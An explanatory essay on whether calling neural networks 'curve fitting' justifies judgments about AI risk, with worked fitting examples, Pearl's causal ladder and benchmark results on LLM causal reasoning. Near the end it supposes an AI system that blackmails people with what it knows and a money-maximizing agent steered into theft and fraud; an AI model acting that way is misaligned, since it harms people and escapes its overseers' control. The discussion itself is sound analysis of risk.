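# How the curve-fitting framing of neural networks shapes engineers' risk judgments

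## What curve fitting is, and in what sense a neural network does it

Curve fitting means choosing the parameters of a function, the adjustable numbers in it, so that its outputs match given examples as closely as possible. Statisticians have fitted lines to measurements this way for two centuries. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image generators, is a function with millions or billions of parameters, and training similarly adjusts them until the outputs match the examples. Many engineers and scientists conclude from this that neural networks are "just curve fitting", and that the dangers people attribute to artificial intelligence (AI), including a loss of human control over it, are small or at least familiar.

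The curve-fitting framing is the view that one should understand a neural network, and judge its risks, as a statistical model fitted to data. It combines a description of how networks are made with conclusions about what they can do and how much harm they might cause. The description is textbook material. *Understanding Deep Learning* (Prince, 2023) introduces machine learning as the part of AI that "learns to make decisions by fitting mathematical models to observed data". The conclusions are much more open to dispute, and judging them requires some idea of what fitting involves.

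### Four points, a line and a small network

Suppose a fitting procedure is given four pairs, each an input x and an output y: (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). The rule behind them is y = x², but the procedure receives only the pairs. The simplest candidate is a straight line, y = a + bx. It has two parameters, the height a at which the line crosses the vertical axis and the slope b. Different values of a and b give different lines, so the equation describes a family of functions, and fitting picks one of them.

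To pick a line, we need a measure of how badly each one fits the examples, called the loss. The usual choice for a problem like this is least squares, which adds up the squared gaps between the line and each example. The flat line with a = 0 and b = 0 misses the four points by 0, 1, 4 and 9, so its loss is 0 + 1 + 16 + 81 = 98.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. At the flat line it is −28 for a and −72 for b, so raising either one reduces the loss, and raising the slope, b, reduces it faster. Each step changes every parameter by a small fraction of its gradient, in the direction that lowers the loss. With a fraction of 0.01, a becomes 0.28 and b becomes 0.72, and the loss drops from 98 to about 48. A second step brings it to about 26. After many more steps the parameters settle at the line y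 = 3x − 1, with a loss of 4, the lowest possible for a straight line. A formula can also find this line directly. Gradient descent matters because it still works for functions that have no such formula, such as neural networks.

A line cannot bend, and these points do not lie on a line. A neural network gets around this by adding up simple bent pieces. The most common piece is the rectified linear unit, or relu, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. The first network that Prince presents has three such units and ten parameters, and one setting of the ten gives this function:

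relu(x) + 2relu(x − 1) + 2relu(x − 2)

The function is flat to the left of zero. The first unit switches on at x = 0 and gives a slope of 1, the second raises the slope to 3 at x = 1, and the third raises it to 5 at x = 2. At x = 3 the three terms are 3, 4 and 2, which add up to 9. The function passes through all four points, so its loss is zero. Training such a network works as it did for the line, except that the gradient has ten entries instead of two. A run from a random start might well end at a different set of ten numbers that fits about as well.

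| x | Rule (x²) | Line (3x − 1) | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 1.5 (new) | 2.25 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 (new) | 100 | 29 | 44 |

Practitioners, meaning anyone who builds or studies these systems, already have the outputs for the training examples. They want to know about generalization, which is how the trained model behaves on other inputs, so they keep some examples out of training and compute the loss on these test examples afterwards. A model that is too rigid for the data, like the line here, underfits. A very flexible one can overfit, which means that it reproduces chance details of the training examples, although very large networks do this less than classical statistics would suggest.

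The network is close to the rule at x = 1.5, where the line is not, but both are badly wrong at x = 10. Test examples drawn from between 0 and 3 would never have revealed the network's error at x = 10, because the network stays within 0.25 of the rule in that range. Past x = 2, the network's output is a straight line with a slope of 5, however large the input. A difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use is called distribution shift.

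### Text as the data

A language model is a network that predicts the next token, a word or a piece of a word, from the text before it. Prince uses the example sentence "It takes great courage to let yourself appear weak". If each word counts as one token, the sentence supplies nine training examples. In one, the input is "It takes great" and the correct output is "courage". In the next, the input is "It takes great courage" and the correct output is "to". No human has to label anything, because each correct output is simply the next token in the text.

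When a network predicts text, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, because words do not lie on a numerical scale and squaring the gap between two of them makes no sense. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. It is about 0.69 if that probability was 0.5 and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss over all positions in the training text.

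Prince derives both least squares and the next-token loss from one method, maximum likelihood. An engineer chooses a probability distribution for the output, has the network compute that distribution's parameters, and adjusts the network to make the training data as probable as possible. The method gives least squares when the distribution is a bell curve of fixed width, and the next-token loss when it is a distribution over a list of categories. Next-token prediction is therefore curve fitting in the same technical sense as drawing a line through four points.

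Scale changes what the word "curve" brings to mind. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters fitted to 300 billion tokens. Its input can be any sequence of up to 2,048 tokens. Anyone can see which inputs lie between the data and which lie beyond them in the four-point example, but this is much harder with text. Prince writes that it is unclear how far GPT-3 is "extrapolating from learned examples rather than merely interpolating or copying verbatim".

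The fitted function only maps a text to a set of probabilities for the next token. A short piece of ordinary code produces essays and computer programs by repeatedly drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the end of the text, and running the network on the longer text.

### What reinforcement learning changes

After next-token training, developers of current chatbots use reinforcement learning, in which the model acts and receives a score instead of being shown the right answer. Training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring actions more likely. In chess, for instance, the only score may be a win or a loss at the end, so the training procedure has to determine which moves contributed to the result.

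One widely used family of methods goes by the name of policy gradient. A policy is a function from a situation to a probability for each available action, and for a language model the action is the next token or a whole answer. Written side by side, the two kinds of update look like this:

Fitting: change in parameters ∝ gradient of log p(given answer)

Policy gradient: change in parameters ∝ score × gradient of log p(model's own answer)

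The arithmetic of the reinforcement learning update largely supports calling it "more curve fitting". Benhamou (2019), in *Similarities between policy gradient methods in reinforcement learning and supervised learning*, proved that policy gradient methods can be written as a supervised learning problem, in which the answers are given, by putting rewards in place of the labels. *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients* (2024) describes these methods as a modified maximum-likelihood fit in which each action is weighted by its estimated value. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) goes further and brings fixed data and suitable reinforcement learning targets under one likelihood formula, so that both can use the same loss and training program.

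Suppose a language model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, a success rate of 0.25. Under MaxRL, a recent method that *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) analyses, each correct attempt gets a weight of 3 and each wrong one a weight of −1. The update makes the two correct attempts more probable and the six wrong ones less probable. Ordinary next-token training has no negative weights, because it trains the model to imitate every token in the data.

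The larger change is in where the examples come from. The four points stay the same whichever line is tested. In reinforcement learning, the model's current parameters determine which attempts it makes, and those attempts are the data for the next update. Benhamou treats this as the fundamental difference between reinforcement and supervised learning: an agent's decision may influence the state it meets next, while in supervised learning the next example is the same whatever the model outputs. An identity in Prince implies that if all the model's attempts carried the same weight, the update would average out to zero, so everything the model learns about which behaviour is better comes from the score.

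*NFT* (2025), a paper on training language models in mathematics, notes that this score, the reward, can be an arbitrary function whose gradient is unknown. It can come from a program that checks answers or from a human rating. The designers therefore specify how to grade behaviour, but not what the behaviour should be. Prince gives the example of a robot that earns rewards for reaching checkpoints on an obstacle course. It may learn to move by lying on its side and pushing with one leg, even though no dataset contained an example of this.

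Reinforcement learning counts as curve fitting only if the term is defined broadly. It does not match given examples, since no one provides any, but it does adjust a function's parameters by gradient steps to improve a number. If that is enough to count as curve fitting, the term no longer implies that the result resembles some body of data.

### What the universal approximation theorem says

People arguing about what fitted functions can do often cite a theorem about networks with a single layer of units, like the one above. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K of the input space, and any tolerance ε > 0, there is such a network g, with enough units, for which |f(x) − g(x)| < ε at every point x in K. George Cybenko proved this in 1989 for one class of units, and Kurt Hornik extended it to a wider class in 1991.

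For x² it is easy to build such a network by hand. Continue the pattern of the three-unit network up to x = 9:

relu(x) + 2relu(x − 1) + 2relu(x − 2) + … + 2relu(x − 9)

These ten units stay within 0.25 of x² everywhere between 0 and 10 and give exactly 100 at x = 10, so a network that gets x = 10 right exists. Placing the bends twice as densely cuts the largest error to about 0.06.

Training on the four points cannot find it, though. The seven added units all output zero at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the loss does not depend on the weights that multiply them, and the gradient for those weights is zero. With all seven weights at 2, the network gives 100 at x = 10. With all of them at 0 it gives 44, and with all of them at −2 it gives −12. The loss is zero in every case. Large networks have the same freedom on a much larger scale. Prince describes families of solutions that agree at every training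 example and differ in between. Since these solutions fit the data equally well, which one training reaches depends on the starting values, the design of the network and the details of the training algorithm.

Textbooks therefore treat whether a good network exists and how to find it as separate questions. *Deep Learning*, another textbook, first establishes that networks can approximate any desired function, then turns to finding the parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a survey of the theory, treats approximation, optimization and generalization as separate bodies of mathematics and places the theorem under approximation.

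The theorem also guarantees nothing about inputs outside the region K. The ten-unit network is a straight line from x = 9 onwards, and at x = 20 it gives 290 where the rule gives 400. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) concludes from this that "a network knows nothing outside the support of the data". The theorem does not support that conclusion, because K is a region the mathematician chooses. It can be as large as one likes, such as from 0 to a million, and has no particular connection to where the training data lie. The lack of a guarantee outside K also doesn't prove that a network fails there. For relu networks and a curve like x², failure far enough out is certain, because the network eventually becomes a straight line and x² grows faster than any straight line. Whether large networks trained on varied data fail on the new inputs that people care about is a question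 for experiments.

### From the description to the conclusions

A neural network is a fitted function, subject to the reservation about reinforcement learning. That description alone does not establish the conclusions that people who adopt the framing usually draw from it: that a network's abilities are limited, that it is a tool, or that its risks are those of ordinary software.

Judea Pearl's 2018 remark that deep learning amounts to "just curve fitting" is the best-known expression of the claim about abilities. Almost any input-output behaviour one could name is a function, and the theorem rules out very few of them. Concluding that a network is limited because it is fitted therefore requires a further claim about which functions training can reach, or how they behave on new inputs. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) accepts that the capacity of networks to represent functions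 is not the bottleneck. It objects that the theorem does not show that anyone can learn, or even specify, the right function for a complex system. That may be a good argument, but it depends on a premise about complex systems, and a critic would have to attack that premise.

The word "tool" here means a system that does only what a user directs and has no aims of its own. An agent, by contrast, chooses actions over many steps to bring about some outcome. Calling a system a function leaves open which it is. A chess-playing network is a fitted function that maps a position to a move. It is still a fitted function when it runs in a loop and keeps choosing moves that lead towards a win while an opponent tries to prevent one. To conclude that a network is a tool because it is a fitted function, someone must also assume that fitting cannot produce functions of this kind outside games, or that nobody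 will connect them to anything important.

The comparison with ordinary software assumes that testing will reveal serious faults before they do damage. The four-point network would pass any number of tests between 0 and 3 with an error of at most 0.25, yet at x = 10 it is off by 56. A programmer who finds a bug in conventional code can also usually trace it to particular lines and rewrite them, but a fitted function has no such lines. Prince says of deep learning systems that "we do not usually know exactly how or based on what information" they make decisions. People often base the comparison on the other two conclusions, reasoning that if a system has narrow abilities and no aims, the worst it can produce is a malfunction or a misuse. That reasoning is only as strong as those two conclusions.

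Prince accepts the curve-fitting description in full without taking it as reassurance about risk. The introductory chapter says that a text model "only knows about the statistics of language" and does not understand what its output means. Seven pages away, the same chapter lists existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control over humanity's future, among the concerns that AI raises. It warns that in the worst case people will be unable to control an AI system "or even understand its motives".

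## The argument that curve fitting is too limited to be intelligent

Researchers described neural networks as fitted functions for about thirty years before the description became famous as a criticism. Critics argue that fitting can only reproduce patterns in data, and that intelligence takes something more. The best version of this argument uses Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect. The mathematics is sound, but it is much less clear how far it applies to language models, and Pearl has revised his view of that.

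### How the phrase became a criticism

*Nonlinear Signal Processing Using Neural Networks* (Lapedes and Farber, 1987) presented the curve-fitting description as good news for engineers. It described backpropagation, the method for computing a network's gradients, as a nonlinear extension of an algorithm that signal engineers already used. The paper's networks predicted points in a chaotic time series orders of magnitude more accurately than conventional methods. Lapedes and Farber (1988) reasoned that anyone who can uncover the rule behind such a series may be able to predict its future. On this view, fitting was a way to learn about the process that produced the data.

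Statisticians soon began to treat neural networks as part of their own field. Halbert White, an econometrician, argued in 1989 that learning in neural networks is a statistical procedure, to which the usual theory of estimation applies. Warren Sarle, of the software company SAS, pointed out in 1994 that the most common networks were nonlinear regression models and that ordinary statistical software could fit them. These arguments made some of the publicity around networks look exaggerated, but they did not establish any limit on what networks could do.

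*The limitations of deep learning* (2017), a blog post by François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, describes a deep network as "just" a chain of simple, continuous geometric transformations. Each input is a point in a space with many dimensions, and each layer moves the points a little closer to the right outputs. Chollet compared this to uncrumpling a paper ball. The method works if the transformation is smooth and the training examples cover the inputs densely. He inferred that programming, long-term planning and the scientific method were out of reach for these networks "no matter how much data you throw at them". In his view, a model trained on millions of product descriptions, each paired with its source code, still could not turn a new description into a program.

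That prediction was wrong. Language models now write working software from instructions in plain English. For *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) used the AI tools Claude and Codex to build the infrastructure for their experiments on machine reasoning. The networks behind such tools still match Chollet's description. The mistake was to assume further that a network able to program would be too large to build, too hard to train or short of suitable data.

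Pearl, a computer scientist who won the 2011 Turing Award for work on reasoning with probabilities, gave the criticism a theoretical basis. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) placed deep learning "side by side with textbook curve-fitting exercises". A footnote credits his colleague Adnan Darwiche with the similar term "function-fitting". The phrase reached a wider public through Quanta Magazine's interview with Pearl, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*. When the interviewer suggested that he was not very impressed with machine learning, Pearl replied that he was very impressed, because nobody had expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems.

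In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined the term "stochastic parrot" for a language model that strings together words according to how they combined in its training text, "without any reference to meaning". Experimental data would partly address Pearl's objection, which concerns causes, but it would not address theirs, because they hold that a system trained only on the form of language has no access to what the words are about.

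The phrases "stochastic parrots" and "curve fitting" are both still in use. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) puts stochastic parrots at one end of a scale and artificial general intelligence, usually meaning a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, at the other. It treats the position of real large language models (LLMs) on that scale as something to measure. *Curve Fitting*, a popular reference page in the You On AI Field Guide, treats the matter as settled. It uses the phrase to explain why a system that drafts a competent legal brief will also cite a case that does not exist. It also credits Pearl with the view that scaling improves a system on the first level of causal reasoning "and nothing else", which is close to what he thought in 2018.

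### Pearl's ladder

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The bottom level is association, written P(y | x), such as how often patients who received treatment B recover. The next is intervention, written P(y | do(x)), such as how many patients would recover if doctors gave everyone B. The top level is counterfactuals, which ask what would have happened in a case whose outcome is already known, such as whether treatment A would have worked for a patient who received B and did not recover.

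Answering a question on one rung requires information from that rung or a higher one. A model fitted to passive observations has information only from the bottom rung, however many observations there are. According to Pearl, researchers often object that deep learning does more than maximize fit because it also tries to avoid overfitting. He replies that a system that optimizes any property of the observed data, without referring to anything outside the data, stays on the bottom rung.

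Medical records from 1986 show why. They cover 700 patients with kidney stones, half of whom received treatment A and half treatment B.

| Recovered | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |
| Adjusted for stone size | 83.3% | 77.9% |

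Treatment B looks better overall, but treatment A did better with both small and large stones. Doctors gave A mostly to patients with large stones, which are harder to treat by either method, and this lowered A's overall success rate.

To estimate what would happen if every patient received the same treatment, Pearl's adjustment formula takes the recovery rate for each stone size and weights it by how common that size is among all the patients. There were 357 small stones and 343 large ones, so the weights are 0.51 and 0.49:

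P(recovery | do(A)) = 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833

P(recovery | do(B)) = 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

A is now about 5 points ahead, where the raw rates had it about 5 points behind. (This assumes that nothing besides stone size influenced both the doctors' choice and the recovery.)

A network that takes the treatment and the stone size as inputs, and fits these records as closely as possible, outputs the four recovery rates in the top two rows. The only remaining step is to take a weighted average of those rates, but the decision to do so comes from outside the data. It rests on our knowledge that a stone has its size before the doctor chooses a treatment.

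Suppose that the same 700 rows recorded whether the patient had a complication after treatment instead of stone size, with "small" meaning no complication and "large" meaning a complication, and that doctors had assigned the treatments by coin toss. Treatment A then led to complications in 263 of 350 patients, and B in only 80 of 350. Weighting both treatments by the same mix of complications would hide A's main drawback, so the raw comparison is the right one, and B is the better treatment. The numbers in the table, the best-fitting network and its loss are all the same as before, but the correct choice has reversed.

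We cannot determine from the 700 rows which story is true. Pearl likewise points out that the assumptions in the causal diagram behind the adjustment formula have no testable implications in the data, so the estimate depends entirely on them. Bareinboim and colleagues proved the general result in 2022. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarizes it as showing that, for almost all causal models, observational data underdetermine the answers on the two higher rungs.

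Even a perfect experiment can leave a counterfactual question unanswered. Suppose an experiment has established that, of 1,000 patients with small stones, treatment A would cure 931 and treatment B would cure 867. Of the 133 patients B would not cure, A would cure between 64 and 133. The minimum is 64 because at most 867 of A's 931 cures can be patients whom B would also cure. The experiment cannot narrow this range, because doctors cannot give the same patient both treatments from the same starting point. So if B has not cured a patient, the chance that A would have worked could be anything from 48% to 100%.

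The argument doesn't depend on the learner being a neural network. A human statistician who had the same 700 rows and didn't know what the columns meant could learn no more from them. The argument limits what a certain kind of data can establish, so it applies to neural networks only if they have no other kind.

### What text and experiments add

Pearl has acknowledged that language models do have causal information, because their training text contains it. In an interview for *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, he said he'd had to reconsider his proof because he had not allowed for this. He had tried ChatGPT on an example from *The Book of Why*, his book with Mackenzie, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal. The question was whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had held fire. After some digressions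 and further prompting, ChatGPT explained that the second soldier's shot would still have killed the prisoner, an answer Pearl graded A+.

In that interview Pearl said that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text". He was more careful in a later podcast, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*. There he said that the restrictions still hold and that language models do not violate them, because the models learn from "assumptions-laden world models authored by you and me" rather than from raw records of smokers and patients. Articles by physicians who have already interpreted the records are one example. In the kidney stone case, one sentence of text can supply the missing fact that stone size came first and influenced the choice of treatment.

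Researchers already use language models for causal analysis. Emre Kiciman told Communications of the ACM that the models capture a lot of domain knowledge that people can use in this work.

*At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, names two ways besides text to climb Pearl's ladder of causation. The data may include records of people who made decisions and saw what followed, or the learner may act and observe the results itself. Mackenzie asked about reinforcement learning, which works in the second way, and Pearl placed it at "level one and three-fourths". He said that a chess program can learn that one move wins more often than another, but that it can infer nothing about a third move it has not tried and cannot work out the effect of combining two actions it has only tried separately.

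Pearl's description seems too strict. Chess programs constantly encounter positions that never came up in training, and they often rate the available moves very well. Some of this ability comes from the fitted network's generalization, and the rest comes from searching ahead with the rules of chess, which amount to a complete causal model supplied by the programmers. Pearl's description fits better in medicine or economics, where nobody can write down the rules.

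A theoretical result also counts against the view that people have to build causal models into a system. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) notes that Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that robust prediction across a rich class of interventions is connected to having a causal model. If training requires a system to perform well under enough different interventions, it can do so only by learning something that works as a causal model.

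Pearl (2021), in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, allowed that learning from raw experience might be a valid account of how evolution produced human knowledge, but he considered it a bad research strategy. Evolution is slow, and in an emergency such as the COVID-19 pandemic people must act on sparse and unreliable data, which they can only interpret with a model of how epidemics spread. This argument about speed and practicality is much weaker than a proof that learning from raw experience cannot produce such knowledge.

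Pearl still holds that language models lack a causal model of their own. He told Mackenzie that ChatGPT could handle the firing squad problem but would need prompting from scratch for a problem about inoculations with the same structure. In the Peterman interview, he proposed testing whether a system could work as an automated scientist if it had raw data about patients, smoking and cancer and could run some experiments, but had no access to articles from the internet. He thought current language models could not.

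### Tests of causal reasoning in language models

CLadder, a benchmark from 2023, contains yes-or-no questions from all three rungs, with correct answers computed from a formal causal model. Guessing would score about half. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports that GPT-4 got 70.40% right overall and 62.05% on counterfactuals. Clarke and colleagues found that recent reasoning models regularly exceed 90% on a new set of 9,866 questions.

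They do not think this shows causal reasoning. Many of the questions state how often an outcome occurs with and without some condition, then ask whether bringing about the condition would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the right answer. The same comparison picks the wrong treatment in the kidney stone case, so very few of these questions can involve a reversal like that one. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, scored 87% by learning from surface features of the wording.

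Clarke and colleagues then deleted the background conditions and the causal graph from the questions, which left no unique answer to calculate. Five leading models' scores fell by between 0.6 and 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time until the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working", after which it was almost always wrong. On CounterBench, a similar benchmark from another team, leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than random guessing.

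The deletion results are better evidence about the benchmark than about the models, because a careful person without the causal graph would also fall back on comparing the two rates. The sensitivity to a single word and the CounterBench scores are stronger evidence against the models, though CounterBench seems to have surface patterns too, since the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1% on it. CLadder also leaves out the hardest part of the kidney-stone problem. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that each question supplies the causal graph and the numbers, so the model never has to judge whether the evidence supports a causal claim.

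Some of the brittleness seems to arise when a model produces an answer, not only from what it has learned. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a check on whether a model can carry out an intervention and predict its counterfactual result consistently. Using the check to reject bad answers improved performance in several model families without further training, so those models could already produce better answers.

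Open-ended questions are harder to grade. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 such questions, including what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62 out of 100. However, another language model graded the answers, and half the score measures whether an answer spells out its causal links, even if those links are false. The result is therefore better evidence of how models explain their answers than of whether they understand causes.

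Experiments provide a more direct test, because the researchers know the true causes and the model has to find them. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generated random causal systems and let models investigate them. Given only observations of six-variable systems, GPT-5.2 solved 92% of the tasks, but its reconstruction of the causal graph scored only 0.471 on a scale from 0 to 1. This seems to match Pearl's complaint about good prediction with a poor grasp of the mechanism, although the data explain part of the low score, since Pearl's own theory implies that observations alone often cannot determine the graph. Models reconstructed the graph better when they could combine observation with intervention. Stopping the investigation too early was one of their major weaknesses.

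The benchmark built by Liu and colleagues comes close to the test that Pearl proposed. A model gets a budget for observations and experiments, and must work out which variables directly affect an outcome. The variables have random names, so the model can't use what it has learned about smoking or kidney stones. Thirteen models made 6,727 attempts in total. In the problems with linear effects, 94.4% of the errors that Liu and colleagues could trace came from the design of the experiments. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 results from experiments that held the other variables fixed, it found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 problems. When the experiments let the other variables change, it found them in 9. When it designed its own experiments, it never held the other variables fixed in 15 attempts, even when it was given the causal graph.

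OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran properly controlled experiments without being told to, and identified exactly the right causes in all fifteen problems of a fixed set. Three other models never ran such experiments on their own, but began to when the prompt included a five-step procedure, and got 87%, 73% and 40% of the problems right.

Fifteen problems is a small sample, and the benchmark is easier than most science, partly because it has no hidden variables, which anyone studying real patients constantly has to worry about. GPT-6 Astra also presumably learned from text that an experimenter should hold other things fixed, so Pearl could fairly call the method borrowed, though human scientists borrow it too. But GPT-6 Astra applied the method to systems that no article describes, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a fitted network can only repeat other people's causal conclusions.

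### Which risks the argument brings forward

People who stress the limits of curve fitting rarely say that AI is harmless, but they worry about different harms. Chollet warned that people overestimate deep learning because they readily attribute minds to things, and even see a rock with a smiley face drawn on it as "happy". When a network captions photographs well, they assume that it understands them, but a slightly unusual picture can get an absurd caption. Someone who knows how the network works can also make it label a panda as a gibbon by adding a faint pattern to the photograph. Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned in 2021 about prejudice in training text, large models' energy use, and readers who mistake fluent output for something that somebody meant.

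These dangers remain as systems improve. A model that gets 90% of causal questions right but changes its answer when someone deletes half of a compound word may be more dangerous in a hospital than one that gets 60% right, because doctors will have learned to rely on the more accurate model.

Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, goes further, arguing that neural networks are a poor basis for AGI and that any threat from the AI race therefore lies in the limitations, uses and lack of regulation of current models rather than in AGI. One of the paper's examples is AlphaStar, which beat top players at the strategy game StarCraft II but could not cope with unfamiliar maps. The conclusion depends on what networks cannot do, and lists of such limits have dated quickly. Chollet's 2017 list of tasks he considered out of reach for deep learning, for example, began with programming. Marcus opens *Deep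 Learning: A Critical Appraisal* with Chollet's remark from December of that year that deep learning had entered "diminishing returns territory" in vision and speech, the fields it had transformed.

Pearl does not conclude that AI is safe. In the Quanta interview he also said that robots will "absolutely" have free will, and that we might recognize one capable of evil if it consistently ignored the parts of its software that maintain norms of behaviour. Five years later he told Mackenzie, "I used to feel safe about AI." He said he had felt safe because humanity takes its chances with teenagers and most of the time education works, a reason unrelated to curve fitting. He no longer found the comparison reassuring, because a machine might think a hundred million times faster than a teenager, and he did not know how to begin to talk about controlling it. He thought ChatGPT was already dangerous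 in the hands of dictators and greedy businesses.

Pearl took some comfort in the limits of current systems. "Maybe it's a blessing that ChatGPT is so stupid," he said, because enthusiasm for it was drawing resources away from what he considered the right way to build general AI. But that comfort depends on the limits remaining, and Pearl has spent decades developing tools he thinks would remove them. In the Peterman interview he said he saw no impediment to reaching AGI by combining language models with a calculus of causes, "with the danger that it presents to us". He expected such a machine to need a child's curiosity, which he understands as an urge to control its surroundings. Those surroundings would include people, whom the machine might blackmail with what it knew.

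## The argument that a fitted function is a tool shaped by its data

The argument from limits weakens each time a network learns something critics said it could not learn. Some people who describe networks as fitted functions avoid this problem by not predicting limits. They accept that networks may become very capable, but hold that understanding one still means asking which function its developers fitted, and to what data. In their view, the danger comes from the training data, the objective (the quantity the designers chose to maximize or minimize), and the people who use the network.

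*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways AI might cause human extinction. People might misuse it or have accidents with it, or the AI might adopt goals that conflict with human interests. People who see networks as tools generally take misuse and accidents seriously but doubt that a network will acquire dangerous goals that nobody gave it.

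### Functions instead of animals

*Deep Learning is Function Approximation* (2024), by the programmer Zack M. Davis, is the fullest statement of this view. Davis playfully questions the usual terms in the voice of a naive student of statistics, who calls neural networks "multi-layer parameterized graphical function approximators" and wonders why some authors prefer the name "neural networks". The word "training" brings to mind a wild animal that might turn on its masters once it is strong enough, and Davis thinks many people who worry about AI have absorbed this picture without reading a textbook. Davis got a different picture from Prince's textbook, which reads as a book about computational statistics, and recommends thinking about how a model's outputs interpolate its training data.

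Sinha (2026) similarly argues, in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, that the usual terms for AI systems in public debate distort people's understanding and misdirect their concern. Sinha was writing after a security incident at Hugging Face had helped revive talk of AI escaping human control. Sinha may be right, but "tool" is also a metaphor and can mislead people too.

Part of Davis's more specific argument concerns the loss. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, pointed out that training a system on an exact loss does not create a copy of that loss inside the system for it to pursue in new situations. Yudkowsky counted this as a serious obstacle to controlling AI. Davis agrees that there is no copy but asks why anyone would want one, since someone who fits a line by least squares does not expect the line to contain a representation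 of squared error.

The line y = 3x − 1 from the four-point example minimizes the sum of squared gaps, but it also ties for the smallest sum of unsquared gaps, so nobody can tell from the line alone which loss produced it. The loss only determined how the choice of line depended on the data.

This shows that a fitted function need not contain an objective, but it doesn't rule one out in a large function, since a line has only two parameters and a network may have billions. Davis concedes that functions are general enough for one to implement an agent, and that this might happen at some scale. But Davis's best guess is that the danger will come from someone deliberately building an agent with fitted functions as parts. The essay quotes an engineer, Jack Gallagher, who compares the debate to discussing crash tests with people who think a car can only move if its wheels contain smaller cars.

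### Atari games and a bank account

Davis illustrates the difference with a 2013 result in which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues trained networks to play Atari games such as Pong and Breakout from screen pixels. Davis describes the work as a modest change to Q-learning, a technique then about twenty years old, whereas a newspaper reader might imagine a digital brain learning to play.

Q-learning estimates a number Q(s, a) for each state s of a game and each action a. It is the score the player can expect to gain from taking that action, including a scaled-down share of later gains. The original method keeps these numbers in a table, with a row for every state and a column for every action. The program usually takes the action with the highest number, but sometimes takes a random one to explore. After each move it shifts the entry it used towards a target:

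target = points gained + γ × highest Q in the next state

Here γ is the discount on later points. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the entry for moving right is 4. The move earns 1 point and leads to a state whose highest entry is 5. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the program raises the entry from 4 part of the way towards 5.5.

A table is impractical for Pong. Davis describes the state of the game with six numbers for the positions of the two paddles and the ball's position and velocity in two directions. Even if we rounded each number to one of 100 values, the table would need a trillion rows, and the program would almost never use the same row twice. Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a network. In the example above, the network's squared error is (5.5 − 4)² = 2.25, and gradient descent reduces it. The network generalizes by giving similar values to similar states, including states it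 was not trained on.

This explanation makes the achievement less mysterious, but it also shows where the comparison with ordinary curve fitting is weak. Part of the target is the network's own estimate and, as in other reinforcement learning, engineers have no finished dataset to inspect before training starts. Davis also accepts that we lack a mechanistic understanding of how fitted networks perform their tasks, and that this opacity may pose grave risks.

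The essay's example of a dangerous system starts from AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. AlphaGo uses one fitted function to suggest moves and another to estimate who is winning, and an ordinary search program uses both to look ahead. Davis imagines a similarly superhuman system that acts in the real world, with a fitted function that predicts how much money each action will put in a certain bank account. If the search finds that theft or fraud raises the balance, the fitted function will steer the system towards more theft and fraud.

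The function in this story generalizes as expected, but someone fitted the wrong one. Leaving examples of fraud out of the data would help if anyone were checking for fraud, but the story assumes that the system looks only at the balance. The system is also clearly an agent. Davis argues that engineers made it one by adding a search and choosing what to maximize, and that they could have seen this in the design.

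Davis does not conclude that AI is safe, and the essay ends with "no assurances to offer". More careful designs might imitate processes that people already trust and limit their search to what their grasp of human values can support, but competitors who search harder might overtake them. In a later note, Davis worried that readers would mistake the argument for the sceptic's claim that AI is "just math" and therefore harmless. Davis called that claim ignorant and added that math can obviously kill you.

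### Counting possible goals

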